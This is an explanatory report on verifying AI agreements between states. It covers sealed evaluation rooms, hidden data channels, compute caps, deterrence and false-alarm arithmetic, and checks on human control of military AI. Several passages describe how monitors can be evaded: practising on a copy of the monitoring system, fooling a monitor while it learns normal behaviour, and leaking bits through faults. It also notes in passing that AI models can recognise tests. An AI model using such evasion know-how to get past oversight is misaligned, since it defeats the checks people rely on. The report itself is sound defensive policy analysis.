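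4. The computers rerun the chosen parts of the training, check that it began from random weights, and add up the operations in the whole run.
5. If all the groups agree that the total is under 10²⁵, a "yes" leaves the room.
6. The operators erase the computers' memory.

The Verifier's government learns that the run was within the limit. It also knows how many hashes it received and when, which may reveal roughly how long the training took. It does not learn the size of the model, the amount of data or the methods, although a computer it supplied has processed all of them. The Prover learns which parts of its run the Verifier chose to check, and the third party learns only that the run was within the limit.

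Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the Verifier may ask the same question with different numbers. It could ask whether the total was below 5 × 10²⁴, then choose the next number based on the answer, halving the possible range each time. Ten questions would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions and how often each side may ask them.

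The Verifier may also have secrets to protect. A test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, so the Verifier has a reason to hide the questions even from a Prover that would never train its model to pass them. But the Prover would then worry that the questions were designed to extract something else, such as whether the model knows about a particular secret weapon. Harack and colleagues suggest running separate checks on the hidden tests to confirm that they do what the Verifier claims, but such checks will probably never be perfect.

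### Can each side trust the equipment?

The evaluation room would contain computers built by a rival and loaded with the Prover's best model. The Prover would be reckless to rely on the rival's promise that the computers contain no hidden transmitter.

Under Cankaya's proposal, neither side has to trust the other's chips. The Verifier can believe the result because its own computer produced it. The Prover controls the building and checks everything that leaves, using the same kind of splitters and resending equipment as in the proposed Secure Gateway Device. The resending equipment converts each light signal to electricity and back, which also removes messages hidden in the colour of the light. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as the splitters and the one-way fibres, which they can examine under a microscope.

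A simple, carefully checked computer would be too slow to rerun a large model, so Cankaya proposes having it send the work to a fast, untrusted AI chip without revealing the result the Prover declared. The chip could still make mistakes or fail to return a result, but it could not fake a match because it would not have the declared result to copy.

These precautions make it hard to steal a large file, but a small secret is much harder to protect. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to keep hidden channels in data centres below a thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. At that rate, a two-terabyte file of weights would take about 500 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. He accepts that a leak of even a few bits from the evaluation room could matter, so he wants the room small and closely guarded. A Verifier's computer could also send one bit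 by deliberately producing a wrong answer and blocking the result. The parties would therefore need to limit how many faults they tolerate.

The monitoring equipment could also give an attacker a way in. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a Verifier needs a fairly continuous flow of information, and that each new channel can be attacked. For example, a record of a chip's power use, sampled a thousand times a second, can leak data even when the chip uses confidential computing. Averages over longer periods would be safer, but the Verifier would learn less from them.

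They reply that verification would also bring more people and money to security. American and Soviet engineers built monitoring equipment together during the Cold War, and states could do the same for AI, or publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. This might leave data centres safer than they are now. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody believes that any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. The added risk from verification therefore looks smaller for commercial models, but this argument is weaker for a military that keeps its models somewhere better protected.

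Much of this has not been built yet. Scher and Thiergart thought that secure outside testing was nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but that existing hardware might not be secure enough for use between states. Harack and colleagues say that work on a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately, but that the centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They consider its feasibility one of the main uncertainties for AI verification as a whole. Cankaya has not settled how to supply the evaluation room with power or load new software into it without opening another path for leaks.

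Negotiators could start with sites whose secrets the existing tools can protect. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics objected to this gap, but a deal that covered the bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. An AI agreement could similarly begin with commercial data centres, though this would leave military ones unchecked. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors are less likely to see it by accident.

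## How sure must the parties be, how soon, and who settles a doubt?

Even a check that protects an AI data centre's secrets well can wrongly pass a cheating state or fail an honest one. Governments that sign an AI agreement must therefore decide how much doubt they can accept, how soon they need to know about a breach, and what to do about evidence that could mean either cheating or a faulty sensor.

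The answers to these questions are partly political. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a government's judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

### What counted as good enough for missiles

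In the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), the Reagan administration found this standard too lax. It believed the Soviet Union might break rules of no military importance, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow got away with it. It therefore asked for "effective" verification, which would also detect these lesser violations.

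The two standards were much alike when officials had to defend an actual treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Paul Nitze told the Senate that effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes this definition and notes that the Secretary of State added in 1992 that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

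In *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony, Nitze conceded that the Soviets could hide some missiles in their vast territory. But he thought a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky, and would become less reliable because the Soviets could not flight-test it. This argument is less reassuring for AI, because a developer can test a hidden model indoors as often as it likes and use the results to improve it.

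A breach of an AI agreement might be "significant" if it could change which country is ahead or produce a model that nobody can control. A training run 5 percent over a cap would break the agreement without doing either, but a state that did this every month would show the kind of pattern the 1992 addition was meant to catch.

Any such standard leaves room for exaggeration. SIPRI's *Verification* criticizes both enthusiasts who claim that satellites can read licence plates and alarmists who invent evasions that no monitor could defeat. Daley gives an example from the test-ban debate. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to muffling, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Americans would probably have a similar argument over an AI treaty,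 since US law requires the president to send the Senate a formal assessment of verification with a treaty of this kind (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009).

### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA quantifies both the size of a breach and the time available to detect it. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of a bomb can't be ruled out: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also estimates a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components if it had already built the necessary plants and the other parts of the bomb. Inspectors use these times to decide how often to check. Baker reports that, for the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion.

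The table compares the IAEA's conversion times with rough equivalents for AI. The AI figures assume that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP and that the state has 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Nuclear starting point | Time to bomb components | AI starting point | Time to a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | Finished weights | Hours, to copy and load them |
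| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | Checkpoint with 90% of the training done | 3 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Working cluster, with code and data ready | 29 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | Chips in storage | 29 days, plus installation |

States would find it harder to agree on a significant quantity for AI than for nuclear material. Some critics think the IAEA's amounts are two to eight times too high, but the published caps on training differ by a factor of a thousand. The AI quantity would also shrink as algorithms improve, whereas the danger from eight kilograms of plutonium stays the same.

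The IAEA plans for a state that diverts a significant quantity all at once and for one that diverts it a little at a time. The fictional state with 500,000 declared H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 14 hours if it used all of them efficiently for one forbidden run, or in 29 days if it used 2 percent of them. A Verifier that balanced the state's accounts every 100 days might not discover either run until long after it had finished. A useful timeliness goal for large declared clusters would therefore be days or less, which requires automatic monitoring.

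Nuclear inspectors do not fully meet their own deadlines. According to Baker, they typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so even a monthly visit could come weeks too late for plutonium metal. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the IAEA may accept slower detection in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activities. Such a state presumably has no secret plant for processing diverted material. An AI Verifier could not accept slower detection for that reason, because a state can misuse declared chips without moving them.

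### When does cheating pay?

Let *p* be the chance that the other side detects a breach in time to respond. Let *L* be what the cheater then loses, and *G* what it gains otherwise. Cheating does not pay when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

| Gain from success compared with loss from detection | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | Over 33% |
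| Equal | Over 50% |
| 4 times as large | Over 80% |
| 9 times as large | Over 90% |
| 99 times as large | Over 99% |

The prisoner's dilemma in the first section fits the first row, with a *G* of 1 and an *L* of 2.

A treaty may need no verification if there is nothing to gain from breaking it, meaning that *G* is zero. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, in which the United States and Russia agreed to limit their deployed warheads, had no verification provisions. Woolf reports that the US Secretary of Defense, Donald Rumsfeld, told the Senate that neither side had any interest in evading the treaty, because it only formalized cuts that both had already announced.

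A good sensor does not guarantee a high *p*, because the other side must also respond. During the Cold War, many American analysts thought Washington would not respond to Soviet violations even if it detected them. If a Verifier has a 95 percent chance of detecting a breach but only a 60 percent chance of responding effectively if it does, *p* is 57 percent. This deters a state only if its gain is less than about 1.3 times its loss.

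A cheater must avoid detection every time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that wants to cheat, but only if it can stay hidden. Such an adversary can't keep probing the defences until something works. But it can practise on a copy of the monitoring system and use only the tricks that succeed there.

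Monitoring that is good enough to deter a state may still not protect the other parties from it. If *p* is 40 percent and the gain is half the loss, a calculating government will not cheat. But if it cheats anyway, perhaps because it underestimates the monitoring, it has a 60 percent chance of succeeding.

### Is the prize too large?

Some people expect the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI to dominate the others permanently. If that dominance were worth 99 times the loss from detection, *p* would have to exceed 99 percent, and no verification system described so far comes close to that against a determined state. Daley adds that American and Soviet arms control rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A race for a lasting monopoly may give countries no such reason for restraint, and a leading country that expects to win has little reason to join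 an agreement.

But most breaches would not lead to permanent dominance. If a small forbidden run has a 1 percent chance of doing so, its expected gain is about equal to the loss from detection, and a 50 percent chance of detection (*p*) is enough to deter it. A larger project with a 20 percent chance of dominance would require a *p* of 95 percent. Larger projects are also easier to detect, since they need more chips, more people and more time. If a project has a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, its chance of being discovered is 27 percent within three months and 92 percent within two years.

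This reply has weaknesses. A state could build up a large advantage from many small breaches, so the Verifier would have to add them together. A small breach could also be worth much more than it seems if it produced an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because each improvement would help with the next. In that case, the chance of dominance could rise faster than the chance of detection.

Harsher penalties would raise *L*, and a government that thought its rival was about to dominate it permanently might even attack. But the threat would have to be believable, and it would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

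The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that lets states stop just short of a decisive capability, since one undetected step might then be enough. Negotiators can partly answer it by setting limits well below that point. If a decisive model needed 100 times the permitted training, a cheater would have to hide a large project for a long time. But nobody knows how much training a decisive model would need, and better algorithms will keep lowering that amount toward the limit.

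### How much time would a response have?

In a breakout, a state breaks or leaves an agreement and reaches a decisive capability before the others can respond. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months and the Verifier has a 10 percent chance of noticing it each month. Suppose also that the two governments take three months to settle what the evidence means, and an effective response takes another three. The Verifier must then discover the project in the first six months, and the chance of that is 47 percent. Settling the matter in one month instead of three would raise the chance of a timely discovery to 57 percent with the same sensors.

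The time available depends partly on how far apart the countries are. A secret project could overturn a lead of only a few months, like those Amodei describes among American companies, without a dramatic breakthrough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that is six months behind and keeps working in secret while the leader pauses. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from learning from the leader. Its progress slows as the gap closes and there is less left to learn, so catching up takes 12 months. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

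The warning time also shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret effort that begins two years into the pause catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12. In the main example, deterring a breakout costs more than the countries gain from cooperating once the warning time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. By comparison, a plan from the AI Futures Project includes a five-year pause.

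These dates depend on invented payoffs and on one scenario's guesses about AI progress, so they are not forecasts. But the direction seems sound, and it strengthens the case for combining a pause in training with a limit on chip production, which would slow Gan's clock.

A response can do the most before the forbidden model is finished. The other side could restrict chip exports, impose sanctions, resume its own development or demand that the cheater shut down the cluster. Baker and colleagues also list cyber and military attacks, though they would never want such threats carried out. Daley writes that detection provides "information, not a warning" once the cheater has trained the model and copied it. By then, none of these measures can reliably remove every copy.

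Even a late response might reduce the benefit of a breach. After the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, the Carnegie Endowment (2014) recommended better equipment in Eastern Europe to detect and track cruise missiles. This would make Russia's new missile less useful without ending the treaty. A government facing a rival's forbidden AI model might patch important software or strengthen its defences against biological attack. It could also keep its own chips and researchers ready to restart, but those preparations would also help it break out of the agreement, and its rival would notice them.

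### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a state is cheating in a given period. Monitoring raises an alarm in 90 percent of the periods when the state cheats and in 5 percent of the periods when it is honest. Over 10,000 periods, the state would cheat in 100 and set off 90 true alarms. The 9,900 honest periods would produce 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, would occur when the state is cheating.

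If a second check had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 true alarms and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so the probability of cheating after two alarms would be 77 percent. But a Verifier that acted only after two alarms would miss 19 percent of cheating instead of 10 percent. If the prize were nine times the loss, a single check would be just enough to deter cheating, and requiring two alarms would not be enough. The second check would also leave less time to respond.

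Two governments can interpret the same alarm very differently if one was more suspicious to begin with. A government that had put the chance of cheating at 20 percent rather than 1 percent would correctly raise it to 82 percent after one alarm, and it might regard a more cautious partner as naive.

Repeating a measurement does not help if the error is built into the method. In 1987, the United States accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. American analysts had estimated the size of the explosions from seismic waves, but had not allowed enough for how differently the waves travel through the rock at the Soviet test site and in Nevada. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, recalls that government agencies split three to three and President Reagan broke the tie. The United States used its own instruments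 to measure an explosion directly at the Soviet site in 1988, and withdrew the charge in 1990.

A wrong assumption about how efficiently chips run could mislead the monitors of an AI agreement in the same way. The best protection would be joint tests on the monitored equipment, preferably held before either government has accused the other of anything.

### From an odd result to a finding

Baker and colleagues suggest dealing with ambiguous evidence in steps. The Verifier first asks for an explanation. If that isn't enough, it investigates the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking many more of its records. It can then ask for more detailed test results, or for people to examine material that only machines would normally see. The Prover's own employees could examine the material first, and the Verifier's experts would read the code only if doubts remained. In an emergency,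 the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch off some clusters during the investigation.

Deadlines matter as much as the order of the steps. Suppose a check fails at a cluster of 10,000 H100s. The parties might allow two days for an explanation, five for extra sampling and a week for experts to examine the code, after which the Prover would have to switch the cluster off until the parties settled the question. These numbers are invented, but under them the cluster could keep operating for 14 days after the failed check, about half the time it would need for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

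To separate malfunctions from cheating, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a procedure that ends by attributing each failed check to error or malice. It does not yet specify that procedure. Some cases will probably remain unresolved, so the parties would also have to decide how to handle them. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, which would discourage a state from combining many doubtful incidents into one serious violation.

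Evidence of a violation may not show who ordered it. A company could break the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer could mislead a cloud company. Baker and colleagues would require governments and cloud companies to report violations promptly. A government that reported a company would probably not be its accomplice, while one that stayed silent about a large project on its territory would look complicit.

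If the suspicion concerns a site that the state has not declared, the Verifier may need to visit it, which is called a challenge inspection. The IAEA can ask for such visits under an additional protocol, generally with 24 hours' notice. A state could delete a model in that time, but it would struggle to remove 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment without anyone noticing. A visit would therefore be much better at showing that a secret data centre exists than at showing what it has been used for.

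### Krasnoyarsk, the INF Treaty and Iraq

In 1983, American satellites found a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. Hafemeister considers it a clear breach but not a militarily significant one, because the radar would not have been much help in shooting down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the dispute, argues that Soviet violations were often militarily significant and that the two countries' Standing Consultative Commission had failed to secure compliance.

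The radar was still unfinished when the Soviets gave way, so the six-year delay did the United States little harm. Six years would be far too long for an AI dispute, because Gan's window is less than one year.

The INF Treaty's joint body, the Special Verification Commission, worked well on small problems. The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times in a way the treaty did not allow, and had notified the Americans each time. They changed the practice after talks in the commission. In March 1990, they refused for ten days to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory at Votkinsk, then relented after the Americans modified their procedures.

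The commission could not settle a more serious dispute decades later. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, ten years after the two countries eliminated the banned missiles, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). After 2010, the United States came to believe that Russia was developing a new banned missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that American officials had raised the matter since 2013 but made little progress because Russia denied any violation. They called a meeting of the commission in October 2016. By 2018, the press was reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

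The need for secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, Washington withheld details to protect its intelligence sources, and Russia answered that it could not respond to such a vague charge. Russia also accused the United States of violations. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts under procedures agreed in the commission. The experts could have examined features that affect its range, such as the size of the fuel tank, without seeing unrelated secrets. An AI agreement should settle such procedures in advance, because an accused state has little reason to negotiate them quickly.

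**Iraq.** Inspectors had failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, which probably made governments more willing to believe later that Iraq was hiding weapons. In 2003, the US government was confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors had returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March, and their own searches found no stockpiles either.

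One mistake was to read too much into Iraq's obstruction of inspectors. Suppose an armed Iraq would have obstructed them 90 percent of the time, and a disarmed Iraq, worried about Saddam Hussein's safety, would have done so 80 percent of the time. A government that had put the chance of hidden weapons at 70 percent should have raised it only to 72 percent. A refusal to open an AI data centre would be more informative if the Verifier had already offered a way to protect the secrets inside.

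### A joint commission or an international agency?

The United States and China could discuss suspected breaches in a bilateral commission, where experts could meet privately and correct misunderstandings before politicians took public positions. This suits an agreement in which many problems will be technical faults. But neither side could overrule the other, so the commission could not reach a finding if the accused state kept denying the charge.

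Other countries are more likely to believe a finding from an international agency than one from a national intelligence agency, which has secret methods and national loyalties. Baker suggests that this is a large part of the IAEA's value, though the IAEA still depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without proving a violation, if the state has prevented it from verifying compliance. Baker calls this principle "guilty until verified innocent", but adds that in practice the IAEA seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence.

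Referral to the Security Council would be a weak remedy against the two main parties to an AI agreement, the United States and China, because both can veto the Council's action. An agency's judgement may also fail to restrain a powerful government. The inspectors were closer to the truth about Iraq than the US government was, but the invasion went ahead. Cost should be a smaller obstacle, since the IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, far less than the price of one large AI data centre.

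Daley describes an arrangement that combines features of both. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, would compare records of chip use with inventories and other evidence, and request access when they did not match. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. The secretariat could report which check had failed and whether the state's explanation fitted the records, but the governments would decide how serious the failure was. If the accused state refused access or missed a deadline, the secretariat would report that it could not verify compliance, and the other state could suspend some of its own restraint until the secretariat could verify it.

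## Can promises about military AI be verified?

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes no written text of the agreement. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

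A Verifier would therefore have to start from Bessent's description, and he gave three versions in one interview. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

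Suppose a general orders 1,000 drones to spend a day destroying any armoured vehicle they find in a certain valley, and the drones choose every target themselves. This satisfies the last version, because a human launched the operation, but breaks the first, because no human took part in choosing which vehicles to strike. Compliance with the second depends on whether a "major military action" means the whole day's fighting or each strike.

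China's written account of the September summit does not settle this. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that Xi's phrase there was about AI in general, not weapons.

### The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in Lima in November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they agreed on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

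This is easier to interpret than Bessent's account, because using a nuclear weapon is a conspicuous act that very few people can order. But it still leaves a gap, because a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack formally controls the decision even if the warning is false and there is no time to check it. Neither government could verify the other's compliance either, since nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

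Biden and Xi's promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons may not have needed much checking. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the promise was not prompted by concern that either country was about to do so. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* adds that a US memorandum had prohibited using AI to get around launch protocols a month earlier, though China had resisted a public declaration until the joint promise. As with the Moscow Treaty of 2002, neither side seemed to have much to gain from breaking its word.

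Armies have much more to gain from autonomy in conventional weapons. A drone that needs an operator's approval can't attack if an enemy jams its radio link, but one that picks its own targets can. An army losing a battle would have a strong reason to remove the approval step, so a promise about conventional weapons needs more verification than the nuclear one did.

### What would "human involvement" have to mean?

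The two governments would have to agree on which decisions the Shenzhen promise covers before anyone could check it. A military AI system might plan a supply route, recommend a target, steer a missile or fire at an incoming one. Ships already carry guns that can shoot down missiles automatically, because a human may be too slow, and neither navy is likely to give them up. The parties would probably exempt such defences, and would have to define them narrowly enough that nobody could claim the exemption for an attack drone.

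They would also have to say what the human must do. An officer might choose each target, approve targets that software has chosen, or only have a chance to cancel. Approval can be nearly meaningless if it is too fast. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and may just be accepting the software's choices.

A checkable rule might require a named officer to approve every target of any weapon that can kill people, except for automatic defences on a published list. The officer would have to see sensor data no more than ten minutes old, and could approve no more than 20 targets an hour. The state would have to keep a record of each approval for five years. These numbers are invented.

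At 20 approvals an hour, the officer has three minutes for each. That does not guarantee careful thought, which inspectors can't check, but they can check the rate. The rule would also forbid some attacks that involve real human judgement, such as an officer's decision to strike a moving convoy based on an hour-old report. Armies would resist the rule for that reason, and would probably want the looser wording that makes checking difficult.

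### Why weapons are harder to check than data centres

In 2025, Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rated verifiability as "very limited" today, slightly better than for data centres, but still only "limited" after the same five years. The study made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty might regulate even very sensitive uses in detail, so a simpler rule about weapons might be somewhat easier to verify.

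One reason for the low rating is that the limit is set in software, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave. Suppose inspectors examine 299 drones chosen at random from 10,000 and find that all require an operator's approval. By the sampling formula used earlier for declared computing, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the drones lacked the approval step that day. But the owner could remove the step from all 10,000 with a software update that evening. To undo a limit on missiles, a state had to build something, which took time and was often visible to satellites.

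The same vehicle can also operate with or without autonomy. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control already has a camera, a processor, motors and perhaps a warhead, and it may need only different software to find targets on its own. Inspectors could count such drones in satellite images, but the images would not show which ones choose their own targets. The SALT negotiators solved a similar problem by counting every launcher of a type that had once carried multiple warheads. Under that rule, nearly every armed drone would count as autonomous, which would make a ban unacceptable and a numerical limit very broad.

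Monitoring compute doesn't help much either, because military AI can run on small computers. A drone guidance computer that draws 10 watts uses a millionth of the power of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. Training the guidance software may also take little compute. Eight H100s running for a week at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations, a fifth of the lowest monitoring threshold in the published proposals.

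Inspectors who read a weapon's software may learn how to defeat it. They might find that its camera cannot recognise a tank under a certain kind of netting, or that it aborts its mission after losing its satellite signal for 30 seconds. An army could exploit either weakness the next day. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore worse for weapons than for commercial data centres, where most secrets would help a rival build something and only a few would help it attack.

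### Inspecting the weapon itself

In 2021, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complained that few people had proposed practical ways to verify limits on military AI, and suggested several. Its proposals focused on checking whether machines such as drones contain AI and what that AI could control.

Its main proposal would let inspectors look at only part of a weapon. The parties first designate "verification zones", which are the functions that AI must not control, such as firing. Inspectors then examine the software in those zones to confirm that AI cannot control these functions. In a drone that carries missiles, for example, they might confirm that the firing circuit responds only to a coded message from the operator, and that the navigation system cannot send one. The owner could keep the camera and navigation software secret.

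This could work fairly well for a drone that releases a separate missile, but less well for one that attacks by crashing into its target, because steering that drone is the same as using force. The zone would have to include the navigation software, which is probably what the owner most wants to hide. Inspecting the drone would also miss AI at headquarters that picks the targets and passes them to an officer who approves them all.

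CSET also suggested looking for AI chips and tracing which parts of the weapon they control. Finding no specialised chip would prove little today, since an ordinary processor can run a small neural network. Even if a drone has a specialised chip, it might use it only to steady the video.

Two further measures would check that a weapon stays as the inspectors left it. In the first, inspectors would hash the approved software and, at later visits, compare the result with a hash of the weapon's software. They would have to read the weapon's memory with their own equipment, because altered software could report the old hash. The owner might suspect that this equipment was copying the software. A match would also show only what was in the memory when the inspectors read it.

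The second mechanism uses the faint radio waves that computers give off as they work, known as Van Eck radiation. A monitor fixed to the weapon would learn their normal pattern and raise an alarm if different code produced a different one. CSET said all its mechanisms needed more research. Kimpson's electric-current monitor used a similar idea, and an operator could fool it by running forbidden work while it was still learning what was normal. A monitor on a weapon would also face battlefield interference and an owner who does not want a rival's sensor on its drones.

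### One questioned strike

Another approach is to check how people used the weapon, rather than the weapon itself. For each strike, the state would store a record of what the operator saw and did, and send a hash of the record to the Verifier within a short deadline. The record would stay secret unless someone questioned the strike, and the state could not rewrite it undetected in the meantime.

This is easier than searching for hidden data centres in one respect, because the side that was attacked usually knows about the strike and can notice if no hash arrived. But the rate of hashes also reveals how busy an army is. The state could hide this by adding dummy hashes to keep the rate constant, though it might then submit hashes of two different accounts of the same strike and later reveal whichever was more convenient. The parties could prevent that by requiring the state, when a strike is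 questioned, to reveal the record behind every hash from the same hour, in a sealed room like the ones proposed for checking AI models.

Suppose that at 03:12:40, during a border crisis, a drone destroys a radar post and kills six soldiers. The attacked state says a machine chose the target. The drone's owner says a major approved the strike at 03:11:58, and opens the sealed record.

| Evidence | What it would support | How the owner could fake it |
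|---|---|---|
| Mission order | A commander sent the drone to the area | Prepare a standard order for every flight |
| Console log | Somebody pressed "approve" after seeing the target | Have software enter the approval |
| Login record | The major was at the console | Leave the major's card in the reader all night |
| Coded radio message | The drone received approval before it attacked | Send the message automatically with the major's key |
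| Control-room video | The major looked at the screen and decided | Stage it, or generate it with AI |
| The major's testimony | What the major knew and considered | Coach or threaten the major |

The hash rules out only forgeries made after the deadline. If the state has a day to send it, its staff can wait to see whether the strike causes a scandal and then forge the record if needed. A one-minute deadline would make that much harder for people, but software could still produce a false log during the attack.

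All six kinds of evidence come from the accused state, so evidence from elsewhere could be worth more. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a human did or did not approve the strike. Suppose also that an honest state would produce a complete set of records 95 percent of the time, and a dishonest one would forge a complete set 60 percent of the time. A complete set then raises the chance of human approval only to 61 percent. Now suppose the attacked state's receivers picked up a signal to the drone in the 42 seconds before impact. If receivers would detect such a signal in 90 percent of approved strikes and 20 percent of unapproved ones, independently of the records, the chance of human approval rises to 88 percent.

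The attacked state also has reasons to lie, and it could suppress the recording or tamper with the wreckage. It should therefore have to commit to its radio recordings by the same deadline, before it knows what the other side will claim.

Jamming could provide evidence of a breach. If the attacked state could show that it had blocked every signal to the drone since 03:05, the major's approval at 03:11:58 could not have reached the drone. The owner might say instead that the major had approved the radar post before take-off, but for that to be true, the sealed mission order would have to include that target.

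Even if every record is genuine, the two states may still disagree about whether the major's review was enough, because Bessent's wording does not settle that question. The major had at most a few minutes to look at the picture, and may have approved 60 other targets that night without rejecting any.

### Testing the people who approve

Inspectors could also test whether officers are able and willing to overrule the machine. In a joint exercise, they might show an officer 100 recommended targets, ten of which are deliberate mistakes, such as an ambulance or a friendly vehicle. An officer who approves everything would miss all ten, which would almost never happen to an officer who checks each target and has a 70 percent chance of spotting each mistake.

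This kind of test would measure something close to what the inspected state promised, without exposing the weapon's software. The state would still reveal how quickly its officers work and what they tend to overlook. It could also send its best officers and give them more time than they would have in war. The problem described earlier, that AI models can recognise a test, applies just as much to people.

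Nuclear forces could similarly demonstrate that a launch order passes through several people. But a realistic demonstration would show a rival how long the process takes and whom to attack to stop it. Governments would probably agree only to a simplified version, from which the other side could learn little about the real process.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A much larger group of states is discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, weakened the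 agreement and left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

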